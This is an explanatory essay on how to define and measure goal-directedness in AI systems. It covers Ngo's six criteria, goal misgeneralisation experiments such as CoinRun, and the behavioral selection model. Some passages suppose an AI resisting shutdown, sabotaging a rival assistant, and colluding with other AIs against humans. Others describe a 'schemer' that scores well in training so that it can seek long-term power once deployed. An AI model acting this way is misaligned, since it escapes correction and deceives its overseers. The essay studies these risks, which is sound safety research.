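Planning means considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. Ngo expected highly intelligent agents to be able to do this by default, but pointed out that, like people, they might not always use the ability. Developers might train an agent to consider only certain kinds of plan. A question-answering system, for example, might only consider plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one". One attempt to restrict planning is myopic training, which tries to make a system consider only its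 immediate task.

Adam Shimi, another researcher working on goal-directedness, doubted that such limits make a system less goal-directed and thought they mainly make it harder for the system to carry out a deceptive plan. Ngo replied that a low score on planning contributes to a lack of goal-directedness but doesn't guarantee it. He added that people often consider only actions they have seen others take, which definitely makes them less goal-directed. That seems like a real limit, since people can't choose an option they never think of.

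A system might also behave as if it had a goal without planning at all. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a page that collects posts on the subject, calls this implicit goal-directedness and gives simple reinforcement learning agents as an example. They learn a policy π: S → A, which maps states of the world directly to actions without comparing alternatives. Ngo predicted that an AGI trained without a built-in model of its environment would still end up planning with an implicit one.

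Ngo calls a system consequentialist if it judges which plan is best by the value of the outcomes. Philosophers usually use the word for the moral theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Ngo uses it more broadly, for any agent whose preferences among actions depend mainly on their consequences. He thought it natural to expect this from agents whose reward in training depends on the state of the world. People are far from fully consequentialist, because they often obey deontological constraints, which are rules about how to act that hold regardless of the results.

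A commenter thought this understated how far people fall short, since they also act out of habit or instinct, copy each other, and do things because doing them feels rewarding. The reader who had raised the point about robots' bodies made nearly the opposite objection. An agent can learn to follow a rule because, in some area of life, the rule works better than calculating consequences, and following it can then still be consequentialist. Suppose one doctor never lies to patients because she has found that lies usually backfire, while another would not lie even if she were certain it would help. They behave identically until a lie would clearly help. Ngo's criterion distinguishes the two doctors, but applying it requires knowing why each of them tells the truth.

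Scale is the extent to which the effects of an agent's plans over large distances and long periods influence its choices. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore what happens later. Ngo considered scale a crucial trait for AIs that act in the real world. Because training environments are always small, he thought that large-scale goals would have to come from generalisation.

Ngo wrote that the choice is "sensitive" to such effects, and Shimi asked what that meant. It might mean that the agent values long-term plans more highly, doesn't discount later results, or gives equal weight to near and distant outcomes. Ngo said he meant only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes lead to different choices now. Shimi replied that this must also be a matter of degree, since an agent that puts the long term first once is very different from one that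 focuses on it. Ngo's clarification makes the threshold very low, since even someone who once bought a more expensive washing machine because it would last longer has shown some sensitivity to the long term.

Another commenter asked how Ngo's view fitted a standard example in which an AI has the seemingly modest goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computers to do it. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad word, because he had in mind how an agent thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself. If he wanted to put a cup on a table and found that he had to bring about world peace first, he said, he would shrug and give up. He thought this was because people understand an ordinary goal as applying within an ordinary context, not because he had safe values. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee could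 order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives, but usually doesn't think of the task as maximising the probability of coffee.

A further comment suggested that this was a difference in agency rather than in goals. One system tries to prove the hypothesis by thinking, and another first seizes the galaxy's resources. Both have the same goal, but the second considers larger and more varied plans and knows that it can act on the world. If the comment is right, the criteria of planning and self-awareness already cover part of what Ngo put under scale.

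Ngo calls a system coherent if it is internally unified in carrying out the single plan it judges best. This differs from having consistent preferences, which is what matters to the coherence argument. A dieter who ranks health above cake whenever asked, but still eats the cake, has consistent preferences but is not coherent in Ngo's sense, because one part of them works against the plan another part chose. Ngo's own examples are conflicts between quick intuition and deliberate reasoning, and goals that change a lot over time. He thought such conflicts in humans might be left over from evolution, but he couldn't rule out that an AGI would develop separate modules with similar problems.

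Shimi was not convinced that a goal-directed agent must have one goal forever. Ngo agreed, but said the agent must keep a goal for more than a few minutes and the whole system must be working towards it. Shimi accepted this if it meant having the same goal for "long enough". Neither gave a figure, and perhaps there can't be a single one, since an agent must keep a goal for much longer to build a bridge than to make dinner.

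Finally, flexibility is the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change instead of continuing the same pattern of behaviour. Ngo suggested that an inflexible agent might develop where one initial plan is usually enough, or where planning takes time away from acting. Such an agent's behaviour might be "sphexish", a word that comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the familiar story, the wasp leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow while it inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a little during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and will do this many times.

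Shimi agreed completely with this criterion and thought it very close to psychologists' distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. Habits are fast and take little effort but are rigid, while goal-directed behaviour takes more effort but adapts better to change.

### Scoring some systems

Ngo said that all six traits come in degrees, but he didn't assign grades. The table translates his comments on several kinds of system into four rough grades. An asterisk marks a grade that extends his definitions to a system he didn't discuss in relation to that trait.

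| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| GPS navigator | none* | slight* | slight | none* | slight* | slight* |
| Question-answering system without planning | moderate* | none | moderate* | slight* | moderate* | slight* |
| Question-answering system without consequentialism | none* | moderate* | none | none* | high* | moderate* |
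| Person | high | moderate | moderate | moderate* | moderate | high* |
| Traditional picture of advanced AI | high | high | high | high | high | high |

Ngo thought a calculator probably has none of the traits. He considered a GPS navigator consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes people when traffic is heavy, and said it perhaps had some of the other traits slightly. The asterisks in that row mark guesses about which ones. For example, a navigator gets "none" for self-awareness if it sends ten thousand drivers down the same side street without allowing for the jam they will cause. Ngo considered most animals self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees.

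The question-answering system has two rows because Ngo said that an agent lacking either planning or consequentialism could answer questions. A system without planning could look at possible answers one at a time and choose the one with the best effect on the person asking. It would need some self-awareness, since it has to know that its answers have effects. A system without consequentialism could work through a problem in stages and give the answer it reached, without considering its effects.

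The two systems are equally capable at answering questions and could give the same correct answers throughout a long examination, but they are goal-directed in different ways. Suppose someone asks which chemicals would poison a reservoir and says they intend to use them. Only the system that considers outcomes has a reason to refuse, so the two would behave differently.

Shah's two tic-tac-toe players are also equally capable but differ in how goal-directed they are. The lookup table scores nothing on planning, consequentialism or flexibility, whereas the minimax player scores well on all three within the game. The minimax player has no self-awareness and considers nothing beyond the board, so it is no more likely than the table to resist being switched off.

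The reader who annotated Ngo's text objected that very capable question-answering might involve planning, because people may ask a superintelligent system how to bring something about over many years, and it would have to plan on their behalf to answer. It seems right that such a system would need the ability to plan. However, Ngo's criterion is about sequences of the system's own behaviour, and a system can plan a politician's campaign without having a campaign of its own. Later changes in training could still draw on that ability.

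Capability and goal-directedness may also be harder to separate in the most capable systems. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told the podcast host Daniel Filan that general intelligence of course needs some kind of planning. He also mentioned acting coherently over long periods, such as weeks or months, as one way to understand what makes intelligence general. If he is right, a system that scores zero on planning can be excellent at many tasks but can't be fully general.

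### Why there is no total score

It is tempting to add up each row. Suppose "none" counts as 0, "slight" as 1, "moderate" as 2 and "high" as 3. In the order of the columns, the two question-answering systems then come out as follows:

without planning: 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8

without consequentialism: 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 7

The system without planning seems more goal-directed, but counting planning double changes the totals to 8 and 9 and reverses the order. Multiplying the six numbers gives both systems 0, the same as the calculator. Multiplying has some justification, because Ngo wrote that agency requires a combination of abilities, and a missing ability might make the others much less important. However, he did not choose a rule, and nothing in his definitions supports one rule over another.

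A more cautious method compares the systems on each criterion separately. If aᵢ is system A's grade on criterion i and bᵢ is system B's, then

A is at least as goal-directed as B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for all six criteria

This ordering doesn't require any weights. It puts the traditional picture of advanced AI above everything else in the table and the calculator below everything else. But it doesn't rank the two question-answering systems against each other, since each has a higher grade than the other on at least one criterion. It also doesn't rank the system without consequentialism below a person, because that system has no competing impulses to distract it from its plan and so gets a higher grade for coherence. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

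Ngo faced a similar problem with intelligence. He told Filan about a parody paper arguing that machines can never be bigger than humans, because size includes height, weight and width, and no single criterion settles which of two things is bigger. He thought it still made sense to talk about machines being bigger than humans, and in roughly the same way about machines being more intelligent. The same defence works for goal-directedness when the difference is large, as between a person and a calculator, where any sensible weighting of the six criteria ranks the person higher. It helps much less with systems that have only some of the six abilities, and Ngo thought AIs might well be like that.

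### High scores and the pursuit of power

Ngo distinguished three ways AIs could gain too much power over people. They might pursue power because it helps them achieve something else, they might want it for its own sake, or they might get it without aiming for it, for instance because people hand it to them. Following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he called an agent "influence-seeking" if it pursues power for either of the first two reasons.

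The six criteria matter most when power is a means to something else. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off so that it can keep playing, needs all of them to some extent. It must understand that it is a machine that someone can switch off, and consider actions other than chess moves. It must choose among those actions by their results, including results some way beyond the current game. If part of it doesn't resist being switched off, or if it can't find another approach after its first attempt fails, its owner will probably be able to switch it off.

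A system with all six abilities still needs a goal that gives it a reason to resist, since the criteria describe how a system pursues its goals, not what they are. Ngo gave the example of a highly agentic AI that might never seek influence because it aims to remain subordinate to humans. He also allowed for superintelligent systems that care only about small-scale matters, or whose final goals are rules of conduct and so give them no incentive to pursue power.

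The annotating reader did not think people should expect such restraint by default. An AI that wants to be subordinate might seek influence to create a world in which it can be reliably and optimally subordinate. It might, for example, prevent its owner from retiring, or sabotage a rival assistant that could replace it. The objection is reasonable if the AI's goal is a future in which it is as subordinate as possible, because it would work to bring that future about like any other outcome. An AI that simply defers to people whenever they give an instruction will stop when its owner tells it to, and will never start a plan to keep the owner in office. The phrase "the goal of remaining subordinate" covers both AIs, but only the one that defers in each case is clearly safe.

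Low scores don't rule out the pursuit of power either, since an AI might have power as a final goal while having few of the six traits. Ngo noted that evolution has given people useful short-term drives, including one towards power itself, so it is hard to tell how much of human ambition comes from reasoning that power would be useful later. Humanity took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many people each expanded their influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further than others had.

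### Groups of AIs

This example raises the question of whether a group can be goal-directed when its members are not. Ngo thought it could, since the six traits need not all belong to a single neural network. But a group's goal-directedness doesn't follow in any simple way from that of its members, because it also depends on how they interact.

Whether a group acts as a goal-directed agent depends largely on how its members interacted in training. If they learned mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be goal-directed, even if no member is highly agentic on its own. Ngo saw good reasons to expect some competition in training as well, which would make the group less coherent and worse at following a common plan. Competition might also make the members more interested in short-term influence, because each would have learned to seek influence in order to beat the others.

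The members might also have no experience of each other. Cooperation would then depend on how well their existing skills carried over, and Ngo found this hard to imagine because human brains are so well adapted to living in groups. But he saw an incentive for them to cooperate. If humans and the AIs loyal to them hold most of the power, AIs with other goals can gain by working together at humans' expense.

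A separate question is whether AIs could trust each other. An AI could send a possible ally a copy of itself to inspect, which no person can do. But people can show that they are serious by putting themselves in physical danger, which is harder for an AI to do. Ngo also thought that lying might become easier relative to detecting lies as agents become more intelligent.

Specialisation affects how much one can learn about a group from its members. If they are all copies of the same AI, they should understand each other well and largely share their goals, so examining the original might be enough to predict how goal-directed the group will be. If they have different skills, the group could be much more agentic than any of them. Ngo thought specialisation might make it easier to use some members safely without the rest. He also thought it could make the group less flexible, because when many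 AIs contribute to a plan, the one that carries it out may not be able to rethink it.

The annotating reader saw a danger in the same arrangement. A mediocre stock-trading AI could ask a superintelligent question-answering system how to maximise its profits. Combining the first system's goal with the second's intelligence might let them do what neither would do alone, and anyone who scored them separately would miss this.

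Ngo later explained to Filan why both kinds of arrangement deserve attention. Training a single system as a whole tends to work well because the training algorithm shapes all its parts to work together. But copying a trained model takes few resources, so building one AGI would naturally lead to many. He did not think the number would make people much safer, because the copies will be aligned, meaning that they do what people want, if and only if the original is. He disagreed with people who argued that having many AIs would remove the need to align a single one, and he advised aligning one system first, without relying on messy interactions among many. His reasoning is reasonable for identical copies, but less secure for specialised groups, where safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole.

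### An optimiser in disguise

Shimi's most serious objection was that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together already describe an optimiser, since a system with all three knows it is part of the world, considers many plans and picks the one with the best outcome. To decide which outcome is best, the system needs some objective to judge by, and Ngo hadn't said what it means for a system to have one. Shimi therefore thought that separating these criteria had not removed the difficulty Ngo found in Hubinger and his co-authors' definition.

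Another commenter had noticed something similar, describing self-awareness and planning as basically enough to make a system an optimiser, and wondered whether a system needs both to be consequentialist. The system in the table that lacks planning suggests that elaborate planning isn't necessary, since that system can compare single answers by their effects. But a consequentialist system must still compare something and expect its choice to make a difference. Scale also depends on consequentialism, because distant effects can't influence a system's choice if no effects do. The six criteria are therefore less independent than they appear in the table.

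Ngo agreed that there was much more to do. He had objected to the earlier definition because it relied on an explicitly represented objective function, a term whose meaning is unclear. His own definition relied more on the system representing the values of its choices, and he did not know how much of an improvement this was. The two ideas differ somewhat, since a chess player may feel that one move is better than another without having a formula for good positions in mind. But someone examining a neural network would still have to know what counts as representing a value.

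Shimi thought the older definition had one advantage in that its difficulty was obvious. People can see that a phrase as odd as "explicitly represented" needs to be clarified or replaced. Ngo's criteria use ordinary words such as "considers" and "best", which makes the same problem easier to overlook. Still, Shimi acknowledged that Ngo's approach might be better in the long run, because rephrasing the problem could help someone find a less mysterious way to define the objective.

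Ngo called the list a good starting point and the right kind of way to analyse agency, but he did not present it as precise or complete. It helps people disagree more usefully, since two researchers who differ about whether a system is "an agent" may find they agree about its planning and differ only about its coherence.

### Units, weights and a test

The list can't yet be used for measurement, partly because it has no units. A chess engine may examine millions of sequences of moves before it plays, all within chess. Someone planning a wedding may consider only a few dozen possibilities, but these extend over eighteen months and involve caterers, train timetables and family disputes. Ngo's definition of planning includes both the range of plans and their length, but gives no way to trade one off against the other. The criteria also have no weights, as the two question-answering systems show.

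Ngo also did not say what observation would settle a score. Flexibility is perhaps the easiest of the six to test, because one can change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts, as Shah did in a thought experiment that reversed the rules of tic-tac-toe. Coherence is harder to test, because an AI that abandons a task halfway through might have conflicting aims or might have sensibly concluded that the task was no longer worth finishing. The annotating reader found coherence the hardest of the six to judge and thought it depended heavily on how developers build the system.

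Ngo was not troubled by this kind of imprecision when he discussed intelligence with Filan. He said the industrial revolution enormously increased people's ability to use energy, although nobody had a precise concept of energy when it began. He hoped that a precise concept of intelligence would emerge in the same way. But an engineer in 1780 could weigh the coal a steam engine burned and measure the water it pumped out of a mine, and there are no comparable measurements yet for the six criteria.

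Later work has tried to supply one. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also treats goal-directedness as a continuum, from simple physical systems through living organisms to language models and robots. It proposes tests in which researchers intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one. Ngo later co-wrote *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, which studies coherence in small artificial worlds.

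## How a trained system's goals form and how far they reach

Ngo's six criteria describe how a system pursues a goal, but not where the goal comes from. Bostrom could stipulate a goal, such as counting grains of sand, because he was asking what was possible in principle. Nobody writes a goal into a trained network, so Ngo needed another account of what its goals would consist of.

### Goals made of concepts

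Ngo proposed that a system can have goals about anything it has a concept of, even if the concept is unconscious. These goals may concern outcomes in the world, rules of conduct or the system's own reasoning. People who want to be cooperative or moral, for instance, often think about what kinds of action to take or how to decide, as well as about results.

Shimi hoped to keep some mathematical precision by writing goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Such statements include "reach one of these states" and "never enter this state", the second of which looks a lot like a moral rule. Ngo preferred to ask about the properties of goals directly, because he thought talk of utility functions gave "an illusion of mathematical transparency".

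If goals consist of concepts, they extend to new situations when the concepts do. A child who has learned to be gentle with the family cat will probably be gentle with a tiger cub. Ngo expected intelligent agents to ignore the differences between situations that are similar at a high level, and to apply the same goals in them. He thought large-scale goals would arise this way, since nobody can train a system on thousands of tasks that each last fifty years and involve the whole world.

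He saw several ways this could happen. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the corresponding things in the much larger real world. Someone who discovered that their life had been a simulation, and stepped out into a similar world, would presumably still want good food and good company. An agent always rewarded for gathering resources might come to want as many as possible. And agents trained against each other in a small arena might keep trying to outcompete each other when operating on a very large scale.

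Ngo took this seriously because of the human precedent. People evolved in a fairly limited environment, yet some spend their lives trying to change the whole world through science, business or politics. A few hope to make a difference centuries from now, though evolution never significantly favoured people who cared about events that far away. Ngo also expected researchers to encourage AIs' goals to stretch in this way, since an AI that runs a company has to weigh worldwide consequences over years or decades.

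Predicting a trained system's goals is very hard because it requires knowing which concepts the system will have, how they will generalise and how it will reason about them. Ngo admitted that the task appears intractable, and cited the history of philosophy as evidence that even human-level reasoning can reach extreme conclusions.

### What it takes to give a machine a goal

Ngo thought the example of an AI that converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis rests on an invalid argument, because the argument skips over what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system whenever it solves a maths problem, and the system can only think during training. They might have given it the goal of solving problems by any means possible, or the goal of solving them by thinking.

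| What the system does | Occurs in training? | Score under "by any means" | Score under "by thinking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a proof by reasoning | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Finds no proof | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Seizes computers, then finds a proof | no | 1 | 0 |

The two goals differ only in the last row, which never comes up in training, so the reward cannot favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. If g and g′ are the scores that two goals assign to a situation s, then

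g(s) = g′(s) for every s in training, but g(s) ≠ g′(s) for some s outside it

In the paper's example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say, and both fit the training data equally well. The two predictions can differ on adversarial code, where the engineer can be wrong.

The reader who had raised the Riemann example wondered whether a system might seek influence anyway, much as people launch rockets without having evolved to. Ngo left that possibility open but denied that anyone can assume a system's goal will be independent of all context.

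In Ngo's cup example, the context includes which cup, which table and what sort of action he has in mind. He would give up if the job required world peace, but he had no rival goal in mind. The reader took this to be one goal overriding another, like giving up cake to look for water when dying of thirst. Ngo's coffee drinker likewise orders one coffee instead of ten because they aren't trying to maximise anything, not because they also want to save money. Some people hold all their goals in this everyday way, and Ngo saw no reason why an AI could not. On this picture, a large-scale goal is one with a mental "ignore context" tag.

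Ngo gave two reasons why training might produce goals without the tag. Minds may not extrapolate to bizarre cases by default, and common sense is so useful that it may be hard to train an AI without it. For example, a system that learns to obey instructions does well only if it understands what people mean by them. The reader objected that this seemed to assume the AI was already aligned. The objection has some merit, since a system could understand that its owner wanted one coffee and still order ten. Ngo was "pretty uncertain" which sort of goal would emerge, though he found bounded goals more natural for a task like managing one specific factory.

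The restraint might instead come from a lack of agency, as another commenter had suggested. The two explanations differ on what would happen if a system that only thinks about its maths problems became good enough at planning to see how to take over the world's computers. If it had lacked only agency, it would now take them over. If its goal is to solve problems by thinking, it would understand the plan but have no use for it. Ngo and his cup fit the second explanation, because he can see that world peace is a step on the way and still gives up. The coffee drinker's case is less clear, because someone who never thought of ordering ten might do so once a friend mentioned the idea. So the commenter is probably right about some cases, and those are the ones to worry about, because restraint that depends on weak planning will disappear as systems improve.

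Ngo was less tentative two years later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes that as models become more capable, they will learn some "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Its main evidence is that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. The model seemed to have learned a concept of obedience that did not depend on the language. The paper adds that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step", so a preference for simplicity would favour the goal with fewer limits.

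*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of the paper by Ngo and colleagues, accepts the French example and agrees that future AIs will probably have goals more general than their training tasks. It questions the next step, from more general goals to goals broad enough to threaten humanity. That step does look like the weak point, because following an instruction in French is not a longer or more ambitious task than following it in English. Ngo and colleagues also mention models that can do longer versions of the algorithmic tasks they trained on. This is closer to the kind of broadening the argument needs, but a model can finish a longer calculation without having any goal of influencing the world.

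### A coin at the end of the level

Jaan Tallinn gave a simple example of a misplaced goal in a comment included in Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Two agents learn to get out of mazes in which every exit has the same design of exit sign. One comes to care about exits and the other about exit signs, but nobody can tell which is which until the signs are moved away from the exits.

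Researchers soon built mazes and games of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, it always lay at the far right, against a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

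They called this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, whereas an agent whose capabilities fail to generalise just gets stuck or dies. To make the distinction exact, they compared two explanations of a path through an environment. An "agent" is pursuing some goal R, and a "device" follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

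p(path | agent) > p(path | device), where p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | R) × prior probability of R

On a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path heading reliably for the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered until it happened on a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they acknowledged that the sum quickly becomes impossible to compute in larger environments. They pointed out that a network can misgeneralise without being a learned optimiser.

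When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then sought coins anywhere in a level. This is the most direct support in these experiments for the idea that goals extend beyond the range of situations seen in training. It is also encouraging, because the goal that extended was the intended one.

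Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, still heading right. So only the wall had kept it from going further, and it hadn't learned to stop there. Ngo's resource-gatherer would be dangerous for the same reason. However, a habit of pressing "right" would produce the same result as a goal of getting as far right as possible, and the two are hard to tell apart in a game this simple. The agent's behaviour also didn't match the output of its critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

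Another of their games comes closer to Ngo's worry about resources. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The agent had come to treat keys as something like a goal in themselves, not just a means of opening chests. But it was confined to one small maze and could only acquire keys by walking into them, so the experiment could not show whether it would have adopted a more ambitious plan to get them.

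The CoinRun experiment showed that correct rewards don't guarantee the intended goal. It remains the standard illustration of this problem, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it. It provides little evidence about the scale of a trained system's goals, because the test levels were no bigger than the training levels and the agent could not affect anything outside them.

### Predicting what an agent will prefer

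The early experiments each showed one surprising outcome. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such outcomes from an agent's training history. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Each game lasted at most 200 steps. Twelve agents learned to pursue a single object, and another 96 learned one object and then trained on a second. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

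Training had not prepared the agents for these choices, so they might have behaved erratically. Instead their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of pairs, which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. After the second stage of training, agents still placed some value on features that had mattered in the first. When a feature appeared in both stages, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and kept the agent from valuing new features.

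To explain the pattern, they tracked ten numbers per agent, one for each colour or shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million. In their model, training on one object raises the value of others according to how many features they share and how quickly the network learns each feature. For example, if shape counted four times as much as colour (an invented ratio), training on a red cross would give a blue cross 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring 1/5, so the agent should prefer the blue cross. The model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it could also predict the preferences of agents with two.

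This supports Ngo's suggestion that goals attach to learned concepts and generalise with them, at least when the "concept" is a shape. It is harder to predict which concept a goal will attach to. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse with an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it took the gem 89% of the time. Both teams used image-processing networks of the same broad type.

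Brown and Young acknowledge that their study is limited to one kind of network, one training algorithm, one kind of task, and a single training run for each agent. Every test also took place in a small maze with the same time limit. The results therefore concern which objects an agent will pursue, but don't show how much of the world it would use to get them.

### The same behaviour from different motives

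*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, addresses the question of reach more directly, though it uses argument rather than experiment. It describes an AI in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence what it does. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab any trash near the centre of its view. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose behaviour earned reward, so people should expect an AI to end up with patterns that cause their own selection. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X, and X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one.

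Motivations described this loosely can fit any behaviour, which the essay concedes in the same terms as Shah's objection to utility functions. The predictions come from asking which motivations training would select. Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another model. An agent that wants reward will write whatever scores best. A "schemer" will do the same, because it wants something far in the future, such as many paperclips, and behaves well so that developers will deploy it and give it influence. An agent with a "kludge", a patchwork of narrow motives such as passing these tests and pleasing that rater, will also write whatever scores best if the mixture is right.

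Their code might be identical throughout training. Once deployed, the schemer will try to gain long-term power, while the patchwork agent may behave much as before. The same writer's May 2026 follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that this difference is why motives matter even when they make no difference in training. This is Ngo's puzzle about the maths problems with an added goal that gives the system a reason to score well until training ends.

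Several considerations affect which motives a model is likely to develop. When a model has no habit suited to a new training task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the broad motive that led it to do so. Broad motives may also take fewer of the network's parameters to represent. There are vastly more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. However, narrow habits are faster because they require no reasoning about the distant future. A schemer may also misjudge when nobody is watching and get caught. And if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each could be enough.

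The essay gives no way to weigh these, and nobody has measured most of them. It also stresses that selection acts only on behavior in situations that arise in training, evaluation and deployment. Competition can push an AI to behave consistently in those situations without giving it a goal that extends beyond them. One proposed test is to credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose goal is reward will accept, whereas one whose goal is influence after deployment will refuse in order to avoid detection. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, because a model with the intended motives would also refuse.

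Brown and Young found that the order in which their agents learned things changed what the agents valued, but a version of their model that ignored order predicted almost as well. This is mildly reassuring, because the model would be of little use if an AI's motives depended heavily on that order. It is unknown whether the result holds for a language model that goes through many more stages of training.

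A larger omission, according to the follow-up, is that AIs may change their own goals by reflecting on them, which might turn out to be the main influence on what they want. The follow-up also attributes a huge amount of human motivation to culture rather than to selection in the ancestral environment. If that is right, Ngo's human precedent is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. People who work to benefit those living in the year 2500 may have extended an inherited concern for their neighbours, but they also had several thousand years of religion, philosophy and politics to draw on.

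## Whether a goal is found in behaviour or in the mechanism

A schemer and a coding agent with a patchwork of narrow motives can write the same code throughout training. It seems natural to say that they wanted different things all along and that deployment only revealed the difference. Researchers disagree about what would make that true. On one view, it is true if the two systems would behave differently in some situation, even one that never arises, because having a goal is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. On the other view, whether a system has a goal depends on what happens inside it, and its behaviour is only evidence of that.

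### Three ways to predict a machine

The behavioural view starts from Dennett's intentional stance, one of three ways he described to predict what something will do. Under the physical stance, one works it out from the laws of physics. Under the design stance, one assumes that each part will do its job. Under the intentional stance, one assumes that the thing has beliefs and desires, and will do whatever would best serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Someone waiting for a lift could calculate its arrival from the motor and cables, rely on a lit button to mean that the call is registered, or suppose that the lift wants to collect everybody and believes there is a passenger on the fourth floor.

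Moving from one stance to the next makes sense only if it makes predictions better or easier. Talking about what a lift wants adds almost nothing to knowing how its buttons work, but talking about what a person wants is usually the only practical way to predict what they will do. Dennett went further and held that any system the intentional stance predicts well enough really does have beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it.

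He didn't specify how much better the predictions have to be. This matters because people adopt the intentional stance so readily. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA picked out keywords and turned users' remarks into questions, and some users quickly became attached to it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They left out the design stance and compared explaining a system as an "agent" with a goal and as a "device" with a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues later used these two explanations to define goal misgeneralisation. A falling stone is better explained as a device, because anyone who says it wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's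 program for the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network mechanically takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

Suppose that a toy robot, if it is an agent, is equally likely to be after any of four balloons. In this invented example, the path it took has probability 0.4 if it is after the green balloon and practically 0 if it is after another, so P(path | agent) is 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1. Averaging over all the rules a device might follow gives the same path a probability of 0.025. If an observer initially thought agents and devices equally likely, the probability that the robot is an agent is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.025) = 0.8. It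 would be 0.31 for an observer who initially thought devices nine times as likely as agents.

Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four balloons. Their devices reacted only to the last move and the type of cell ahead, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. Their agents headed for one of the balloons and occasionally made random mistakes. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of each path's probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

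| Path | Score as device | Score as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

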